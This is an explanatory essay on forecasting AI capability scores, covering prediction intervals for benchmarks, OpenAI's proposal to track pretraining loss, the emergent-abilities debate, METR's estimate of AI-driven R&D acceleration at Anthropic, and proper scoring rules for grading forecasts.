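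Pimpale and colleagues gave no prediction intervals for the January scores, so their backtest allows only a rough judgment of whether these results were surprises. With a typical error of 9.5 points and a bell curve, a 90% interval extends about 16 points either way. The interval would be 71 to 100% for the high-elicitation forecast, which includes the result of 80.9%, and 38 to 70% for the low-elicitation forecast, which excludes the result of 74%. However, some of the backtests covered only two months and all used question-answering benchmarks, so a fair interval for agents almost a year ahead would be wider, perhaps wide enough to include both results.

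The researchers did give intervals for dates. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That width of nearly eight years reflects how little the data showed, but it also means that few results could contradict the forecast.

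These date ranges come from bootstrapping, which usually means drawing many random samples from the data and refitting the curve to each. Like a confidence interval, such a range can leave out how far individual models fall from the curve, and it can't include the effect of a new training method absent from the data.

### OpenAI's case for tracking loss

Forecasters also have to start again with a new benchmark once models approach the top score on the old one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should track loss instead of benchmark scores.

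He used the term log-perplexity, another name for loss. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. According to Pachocki, models with losses below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

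The mathematical example is the most specific. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that model began to produce major results. Weaker models had been given such problems too, so the change wasn't simply the result of a new test. But Pachocki mentions no earlier forecast of when the first solutions would arrive, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

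He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, down from 0.76. That drop of 0.06 to 0.08 is similar to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He writes that he doesn't know what the capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

Pachocki stated this expectation publicly on a known date, but almost no result could contradict it, because he names no capability, test or probability. If a model with a loss of 0.69 was good at designing proteins, he could count that as a success, and if it showed nothing new, he could say that the right test didn't exist yet. The loss is his only firm number, and he doesn't say when a model will reach it.

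### What loss leaves out

OpenAI lists four weaknesses of its proposed measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Predicting text isn't itself a task people care about. Loss doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on the test text.

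Comparison is even harder when models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model has an average loss per token of 0.80, for a total loss of 800. Another model predicts the whole file equally well, but its tokenizer produces 1,250 tokens, so its average loss is 800 / 1,250, or 0.64. The second model would appear to have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 range without being any better than the first.

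Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* for comparisons with Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment wasn't difficult. Developers could divide the total loss by the length of the file instead. In the example, after the total is converted from natural logarithms to bits, both models need about 0.29 bits per character, which correctly shows them as equal.

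Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, a base model (one that has been pretrained but not post-trained). He said this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Two companies can therefore compare models directly if one lets the other use its private test, but Suleyman expected future comparisons to need different test data and a measure based on bytes.

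Not knowing the lowest possible loss is a problem for forecasting even within one company. In the earlier invented example for GPT-4, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, and with unchanged training methods, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 23 times the compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.50, but about 25,000 times if it is 0.65.

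The main weakness of predicting scores from loss is that it leaves out post-training. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Abilities improved greatly in that time, and he attributes OpenAI's progress almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Someone in 2023 who knew GPT-5.2's exact loss and nothing else about it would have predicted a model not much better than GPT-4.

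Pachocki offers an explanation for the long flat stretch. He distinguishes creating abilities in pretraining from drawing them out afterwards, and he regards later reasoning models as a way of drawing out something GPT-4 could already do. But this doesn't help a forecaster much. To predict a score from GPT-4's loss, someone in 2023 would have needed to know how much ability could still be drawn out and how quickly developers would learn to do it.

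thezvi also doubts how far the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since many aspects of the models were improving at the same time. The doubt is reasonable, because two quantities that both improve over time will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the growth in capability scores is not explained by loss. He compared openly available reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same base-model loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, for example, about 5 of those points would come without any improvement in loss.

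Ivanov got a similar result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other training text. This result is the best available estimate of how incompletely loss predicts capability scores, though he isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models. His interval describes an average rate, so the range for any single new model would be wider.

Even the flat stretch in OpenAI's chart is open to question. thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, a model of equal quality would have a higher loss per token, and an uncorrected chart would understate the progress since GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

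After staying flat, the losses fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the default hypothesis rather than established fact.

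If it is right, the episode also shows a limit of loss forecasts. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because the small models and GPT-4 used the same methods. Anyone who extended the flat line from 2023 to 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026, when the methods changed.

### A limit set in units of loss

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a stated safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date.

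A limit on loss would have to stand in for a prediction about capabilities, so the uncertainty in predicting scores from loss matters here too. Ivanov calculates that, if his result applies to closed models, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a cap would leave post-training unlimited and that a developer could easily make the measured loss worse while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was insufficient.

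Others valued the disclosure more than the particular limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called loss a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. thezvi argued that the numbers needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is informative. Publishing the loss of successive models would also give forecasters the data to test intervals for loss, which OpenAI hasn't published.

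### Where a prediction interval can be justified

Loss is the easiest quantity to predict within an interval, provided that the developer keeps the test text, tokenizer and training methods the same. The developer can then calculate the interval from small models, as in the worked GPT-4 example. A developer that plans to change its training methods should widen the interval, because small models trained the old way can't be used to estimate how much the new methods will improve the loss.

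Aggregate scores are easier to predict than scores on individual benchmarks, because combining dozens of benchmarks averages out some of the peculiarities of each. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work that could predict the overall score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. A developer could base a prediction interval for an aggregate score on the errors in past forecasts of it. The interval would still need to allow for post-training, which Ivanov estimates may account for about half of the yearly gain.

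A reasonable starting interval for a single benchmark is 13 to 16 points either way, based on the errors of the two best methods in the backtest. The interval can be narrower when the model is likely to score close to the maximum and wider when the score is near the steep middle of the curve. A developer with its own small models might predict more accurately than an outsider working from release dates, but it should show this in a backtest before registering a much narrower interval.

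Predictions for agent tasks need even wider intervals. Changing the harness moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points, more than the backtest intervals allow for. Fixing the harness in advance removes much of this uncertainty, but the prediction then applies only to that harness. Even then, the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was about 20 points too low, so predicting an agent's score a year ahead to within 10 points would require unusually good evidence.

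Nobody can yet justify a numerical interval for a score on an untested ability, because there are no earlier scores to fit and no errors from which to estimate the interval's width. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". To predict a score, someone first has to write the test and run it on existing models.

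## When a result counts as a surprise

Under the simplest rule, any result outside the registered prediction interval is a capability surprise. A developer has to know how many such results to expect by chance before it draws conclusions from them.

### False alarms among twenty predictions

Suppose a developer registers 90% intervals for a new model's scores on 20 benchmarks, its forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and errors are independent across benchmarks. On average, two of the 20 scores will fall outside their intervals. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the chance that five or more do is about 4%.

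Two surprises out of 20 forecasts with 90% intervals are no evidence that the forecasts were bad, but five would be decent evidence. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of results will miss five or more times out of 20 about three-quarters of the time.

A developer could instead use wider intervals to make false alarms rare. With 99.5% intervals on each of the 20 benchmarks, the chance of one or more false alarms is at most 20 × 0.5%, or 10%. If the errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as 90% intervals, so more real changes go undetected. Suppose better training moves a model's expected score two standard errors above the forecast. The score will fall outside the 90% interval 64% of the time, but outside the 99.5% interval only 21% of the time.

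### Why misses come in clusters

In practice, forecasting errors on different benchmarks are not independent. A developer that underestimates how much post-training will add is likely to underestimate it on most benchmarks. PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores, captured most of the variation between models, and forecasting errors probably have common causes too.

The table shows the effect on 20 calibrated 90% intervals, if the errors follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation.

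| Correlation between errors | Average number of misses | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |

The average number of misses stays at two, but the misses tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5, a perfect forecaster has five or more misses three times as often as the simple calculation gives. When five misses occur together, they probably reflect a single surprise.

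To judge all the scores together, a developer has to register how it expects the errors to be correlated as well as how large they will be. For two benchmarks, the usual measure of joint distance is

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two errors in standard errors and *ρ* is their correlation. If the errors follow bell curves, the chance of a *D*² at least this large is e^(−*D*²/2).

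Suppose the forecasts for two coding benchmarks each have a standard error of 5 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If a model scores 8 points above the forecast on both, each result is just inside its 90% interval. The joint result isn't unusual either, since the chance of a *D*² at least this large is about 24%. If the model instead scores 8 points above on one benchmark and 8 points below on the other, both results are still inside their intervals, but the chance falls to about 1 in 360,000. Scores on the two benchmarks normally rise and fall together, so they may have diverged because one benchmark leaked into the training data.

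The correlations are hard to estimate because 20 benchmarks have 190 pairs, and Pimpale and colleagues had only 38 models for their whole backtest. A developer could assume one shared cause plus separate noise for each benchmark. Alternatively, it could register a prediction for the average of the 20 scores and estimate that prediction's error directly from past averages.

### Measuring the size of a surprise

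The interval rule treats a score just above the interval the same as one far above it. Two other measures show how big the miss was.

Distance from the interval is the number of points between the result and the nearer end. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the outcome. With base 2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an outcome forecast at 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one forecast at 1% has 6.6 bits.

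The table uses an invented forecast with a 90% interval of 55 to 65%. Surprisal is calculated from the probability of scoring that high or higher, because the probability of one exact score depends on how finely the testers round it. The fat-tailed forecast is a Student's *t* distribution with the same 90% interval.

| Score | Outside the interval? | Distance | Surprisal, bell curve | Surprisal, fat tails |
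|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | No | 0 points | 3.4 bits | 3.8 bits |
| 66% | Yes | 1 point | 5.4 bits | 4.8 bits |
| 72% | Yes | 7 points | 14.6 bits | 6.7 bits |

The interval rule treats 64% and 66% differently, although the two scores are almost equally surprising, and treats 66% the same as 72%. Surprisal avoids this problem but depends on the far tails of the forecast, where the forecaster has the least data. The same score gets 14.6 or 6.7 bits of surprisal depending only on an assumption about the tails.

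Surprisal can also mislead when a forecast is vague. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over 20 bands of five points gives each band 5%, so a result in any band has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. That looks fairly high, but it is the lowest this forecast allows. A developer should therefore compare the surprisal with the average it expected before the test, which here is also 4.3 bits. Measuring a result's distance from the forecast interval requires no assumption about tails, but a forecaster can keep that distance at zero by registering a huge interval. The interval score, a way of grading forecasts, addresses this by adding a penalty for width.

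A developer that worries only about unexpected strength can register an upper limit instead of an interval. On the bell curve above, a 90% upper limit would be 63.9%, lower than the top of the 90% interval, because the whole 10% chance of a miss is now on one side. The developer also has to register the direction in advance, because applying a 90% upper limit after a high score and a 90% lower limit after a low one would give a false-alarm rate of 20%. Low scores also deserve attention, since they can mean the testers failed to draw out what the model could do.

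A sensible rule is to count a result as a surprise if it falls outside the predicted interval, and to also publish the distance and the surprisal.

### Scores near the limits and small tests

An interval of 15 points either way makes no sense around a forecast of 95%, because it extends to 110%. The usual remedy is to forecast the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. An interval of 1.0 either way in log-odds corresponds to scores of 27 to 73% around a forecast of 50%, and 87 to 98% around a forecast of 95%.

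A gap of the same number of percentage points is a bigger surprise near 100% than near 50%. In log-odds, a rise from 91 to 99% is about seven times as large as a rise from 50 to 58%. If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, the developer should also replace 100% with a realistic ceiling. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0 or 100%, so a developer should use counts of passes and failures there. For example, if a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its pass rate is about 3%.

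The test adds sampling error. If testers draw *n* questions at random from a large pool, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 164 questions, the size of HumanEval, and a score of 67%, that is 3.67 points. If a forecaster can predict the model's underlying ability with a standard error of 3 points, the two errors combine to √(3² + 3.67²), or about 4.7 points, and the 90% interval widens from ±4.9 points to ±7.8.

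The formula overstates how much a score would change if the testers reran the same questions. A model that always solves the same 110 problems and fails the other 54 gets 67% every time. When a model's answers vary between runs, averaging several runs removes most of that variation. A developer that based the interval's width on past errors from a test of similar size should not add the noise again, because those errors already include it.

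### The dispute over emergent abilities

Whether a result counts as a surprise can depend on the metric. Researchers argued about this for a long time in the case of "emergent abilities", which language models seemed to acquire suddenly as they grew.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that loss falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities can appear abruptly. In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

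In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected many examples and anticipated the main objection, that a test with no partial credit can hide gradual progress. On some tasks, they found that loss kept improving while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this could explain only part of the pattern, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

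Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and the errors are independent. The chance of a completely correct answer is then the tenth power of the chance for one token:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
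|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The left column rises steadily, but the right column stays near zero and then shoots up. When the three researchers regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by how many edits would correct each answer, the jumps became smooth curves. They also looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which give no partial credit. The researchers could also make abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing similarly harsh metrics.

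Whether the jump is also a surprise depends on which metric the forecaster extrapolated. Suppose two small models get 50% and 70% of tokens right. A forecaster who looks only at complete answers sees scores of 0.1% and 2.8%, and might register an interval of 3 to 15% for the next model. If that model gets 90% of tokens right, it scores 35% on complete answers, which is well above the interval, so the result counts as a surprise. It would not surprise a forecaster who had extrapolated token accuracy and predicted about 90%.

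Changing the metric does not make a wrong prediction correct. Suppose a forecaster registers a prediction of 87 to 93% for token accuracy, which converts to 25 to 48% for complete answers. If the model scores 94% on tokens and 54% on complete answers, both scores fall outside their intervals. When one metric always rises with the other, an exact conversion of the interval never changes whether the result falls inside it. Here the conversion changes only the apparent size of the miss, from one point to about six.

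Debate continued after the 2023 argument. In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group found that multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answer choices in ways that a smoother metric did not fix. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother metrics. A forecaster can't learn where such a threshold lies from models that haven't reached it.

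Finetuning can help predict abilities that small models don't yet show. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine trained models further on the task in question, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In the best cases, they could use the size of this shift to predict whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. This is useful, but it is a much smaller extrapolation than the thousandfold one OpenAI made for GPT-4's pass rates.

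Some sudden jumps come from the scoring, and others probably don't. For a registered prediction, the cause of a jump matters less than whether the developer names the metric in advance and shows that its forecasting method would have predicted earlier jumps on that metric.

### An outsider's prediction for GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster publicly predicted that it would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecaster had estimated the model's loss from scaling laws and then converted the loss to a score with a straight line fitted to earlier models.

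In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, the forecaster compared a predicted score of 79.4% with GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%, calculated the error as 8.1% (the seven-point gap divided by 86.4), and judged the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter disagreed because the forecaster had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong and it got only 13.6% wrong, so the predicted error rate was about 50% too high.

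Both calculations are correct, but neither settles whether the score was a surprise, because the forecaster gave no interval. We can only work out how narrow the interval would have had to be for the score to fall outside it. A 90% interval centred on 79.4% excludes 86.4% if it extends less than seven points upwards. On a bell curve, this means a standard error below about 4.3 points.

Such precision would have been hard to justify. The two best methods in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which had more models to learn from, would give an interval of plus or minus 13 to 16 points. The miss was 0.50 in log-odds, and a score of 70% would have been a miss of about the same size in the other direction. Sampling error hardly matters, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the standard error at GPT-4's score is only 0.3 points. A fair interval would probably have included the result,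 so the miss was noticeable but not a surprise.

The forecaster had also assumed training compute of 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. A prediction of 79.4% conditional on OpenAI using that much compute was never tested, and an unconditional prediction would have needed an interval wide enough to cover the uncertainty about compute. The forecaster also assumed that GPT-4 would include no major improvement in training methods, and later thought this might explain the low prediction.

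The forecaster converted the 86.4% score back into a loss and got 1.85, compared with a predicted 1.87. If that conversion is roughly right, a 1% error in the predicted loss corresponded to a seven-point error in the predicted score.

### An ability that nobody listed

If nobody registered a predicted score for a new ability, there is no interval for the result to fall outside. People may be astonished by the ability, but under the interval rule it is an unpredicted result rather than a missed prediction. Pachocki's expectation of unknown capabilities at a lower loss also provides no interval to check a result against.

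A developer can still register a prediction about such abilities as a group. For example, it could collect 200 tasks, each of which its current model has failed 100 times out of 100, and predict that the next model will solve between 10 and 30 of them in at least half of its attempts. If the next model solves 60, the number of new abilities is a surprise, even though nobody predicted which tasks it would solve. The prediction covers only tasks that someone has already thought of, so the developer should have outsiders contribute some of them.

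For abilities that no one has thought of, the developer could register the probability that open-ended testing will reveal at least one. It could define a new ability as success on a task outside the published list that takes an expert a day and that the previous model cannot do with the same tools. It would also have to fix the amount of testing, because testers will find more in 1,000 hours than in 100. If the developer registers a probability of 10% and the testers find a new ability, the surprisal is 3.3 bits, which is some evidence that the forecast was wrong but well short of proof. Repeated finds at similar probabilities over ten models would be hard to attribute to chance.

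Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new species as the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once. If auditors logged 1,000 successful uses of a model and 20 were of a kind that occurred only once, the chance that the next successful use would be of a new kind is about 2%. This works for more use of the same model, but a new model may behave so differently that the log provides little basis for an estimate.

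Once someone notices a new ability, researchers can write a test for it and run the test on older models. If scores were already rising across those models, a forecaster could have predicted the ability. But people who know the ability exists tend to write tests that show it clearly, so testing older models can explain a surprise but can't replace a prediction made in advance.

### A break in a trend at Anthropic

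A trend can break even if no prediction fails. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tries to determine whether Anthropic's use of AI in its own research has sped up its progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes passages in which METR estimated, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it "would not be surprised" by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not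 the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but allowed that other causes may have played a large role in late 2025.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which is good evidence that the trend changed. But it is a confidence interval for the ratio of two slopes, calculated after the event. For the change to count as a missed prediction, someone would have had to extend the old trend in October 2025 and register a prediction interval for a year later. Suppose the old trend was 10 index points a year. A forecaster might have registered a gain of 5 to 15 points, and an actual gain of 19 would then be a surprise. Another forecaster, who expected AI to speed up research, might have registered 12 to 25 points, and the same gain would have been within that range.

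The estimate also depends on choices that a resolution rule would have fixed beforehand. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure by including unreleased models. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less authoritative summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the speed-up may not extend to messier work and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

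One group did have a dated forecast to compare with METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's doubling and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The result therefore falls above a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, and has a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits.

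This is close to a capability surprise, but the measurement is weak. If the true overall acceleration was 1.3, which METR considered possible, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, and the forecast might have been accurate. Lifland and colleagues still shortened their timelines considerably and named METR's findings as the biggest reason. That may be a reasonable response to new evidence, but the evidence that their prediction missed would be stronger if they had said in August whose estimate would determine whether it was right.

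thezvi says he wasn't surprised, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He reports that METR's team, by contrast, had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Even the break in a trend depends on which models are included. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the best scores across all companies started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. Someone who had predicted that Anthropic would repeat OpenAI's jump would have expected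 the break in Anthropic's trend.

The direction of a surprise can depend on the measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark chart would suggest. Those forecasts were not predictions of OpenAI's internal measure, so this isn't strictly a miss. But someone who had registered them as predictions of that measure would have recorded a downward surprise in the same autumn that Anthropic's index produced an upward one.

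In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set for automated research. The threshold calls for a response whether or not anyone foresaw the crossing.

Outsiders can't rerun METR's analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The material METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. If Anthropic had put those forecasts on record with intervals, it could later show whether that model surprised the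 company, without explaining what caused the speed-up.

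## How to score a prediction so that vagueness costs something

If a developer registers an interval of 0 to 100% for every benchmark score, no score can count as a capability surprise. The interval rule marks these predictions as correct even though they contain no information about the model.

Checking coverage over many predictions doesn't fix this, because a developer can get the right coverage without any skill. Well-calibrated 90% intervals contain nine results in ten. A developer can match that rate by registering 0 to 100% for nine benchmarks, and 0 to 1% for a tenth on which its current model already scores about 60%. The first nine results will fall inside their intervals and the tenth will fall outside.

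The remedy is to give each prediction a numerical grade that gets worse both when the prediction is vague and when it is wrong.

### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007) call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. They treat higher scores as better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most later work treats scores as penalties. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

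For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that a new model has a 70% chance of passing some threshold. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* has an expected penalty of

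(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, isn't a proper scoring rule because it rewards exaggeration. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

The logarithmic score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% probability and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, is 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score hardly changes, but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite.

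A benchmark score can take many values, so a forecaster needs a rule for whole distributions. The logarithmic score still works if it uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the result. Another option is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *x*])² d*t*

Here *x* is the result, *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability of a score of *t* or lower, and the bracket is 1 if *t* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *t*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the model score *t* or lower?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. The CRPS is in percentage points. If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single figure, the CRPS is the distance between that figure and the result, so a prediction of 60% has a CRPS of 12 if the model scores 72%.

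### A price for width

Many developers would find it easier to register an interval than a whole distribution. The interval score grades one directly:

width + (2/*α*) × distance by which the result falls outside

The symbol *α* is the share of results that should fall outside the interval. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each point by which a result falls outside adds a penalty of 20.

The table compares three 90% intervals centred on 60%, including the 55 to 65% from the coding example. The CRPS columns assume that each forecaster's distribution is a bell curve with the same 90% interval. (The widest curve has 5% of its area above 100%, which a real forecast should avoid.)

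| 90% interval | Interval score, result 62% | Interval score, result 72% | CRPS, result 62% | CRPS, result 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 65% | 10 | 150 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 40 to 80% | 40 | 40 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 to 100% | 80 | 80 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

An interval of 0 to 100% can never miss, but it always scores 100. That is a worse score than all three intervals get when the result is 62%, and worse than the two wider ones get when the result is 72%. CRPS ranks the three forecasts in the same order as the interval score but penalizes the narrow forecast's miss less.

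With the multiplier 2/*α*, forecasters do best by reporting their honest interval. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of a 90% interval by one point. The extra width always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 20 if the result turns out to be above the interval. This helps only if the chance of such a high result is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best interval leaves 5% of the forecaster's probability on each side.

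If a forecaster believes the result follows a bell curve with a 90% interval of 55 to 65%, registering that interval gives an expected penalty of about 12.5. Halving the width, to 57.5 to 62.5%, raises the expected penalty to 19, and doubling it, to 50 to 70%, raises it to 20.

The interval score also penalizes the trick with ten benchmarks. The nine intervals of 0 to 100% score 100 each. If the model gets 60% on the tenth benchmark, the interval of 0 to 1% scores 1 + 20 × 59, or 1,181. The average is 208, about twice the penalty for giving 0 to 100% on all ten.

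Luck can still determine how forecasters rank after a single result. The forecaster with the narrowest interval scores best if the model gets 62% and by far the worst if it gets 72%. Judging who forecasts well requires averaging scores over many results.

### Calibration without sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated too. But the second forecaster's predictions are much sharper and help people decide whether to carry an umbrella. They also get a better average Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.21.

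Sharpness alone doesn't make a prediction good, since anyone can register a narrow interval. A proper score improves with sharpness only as long as the probabilities stay accurate.

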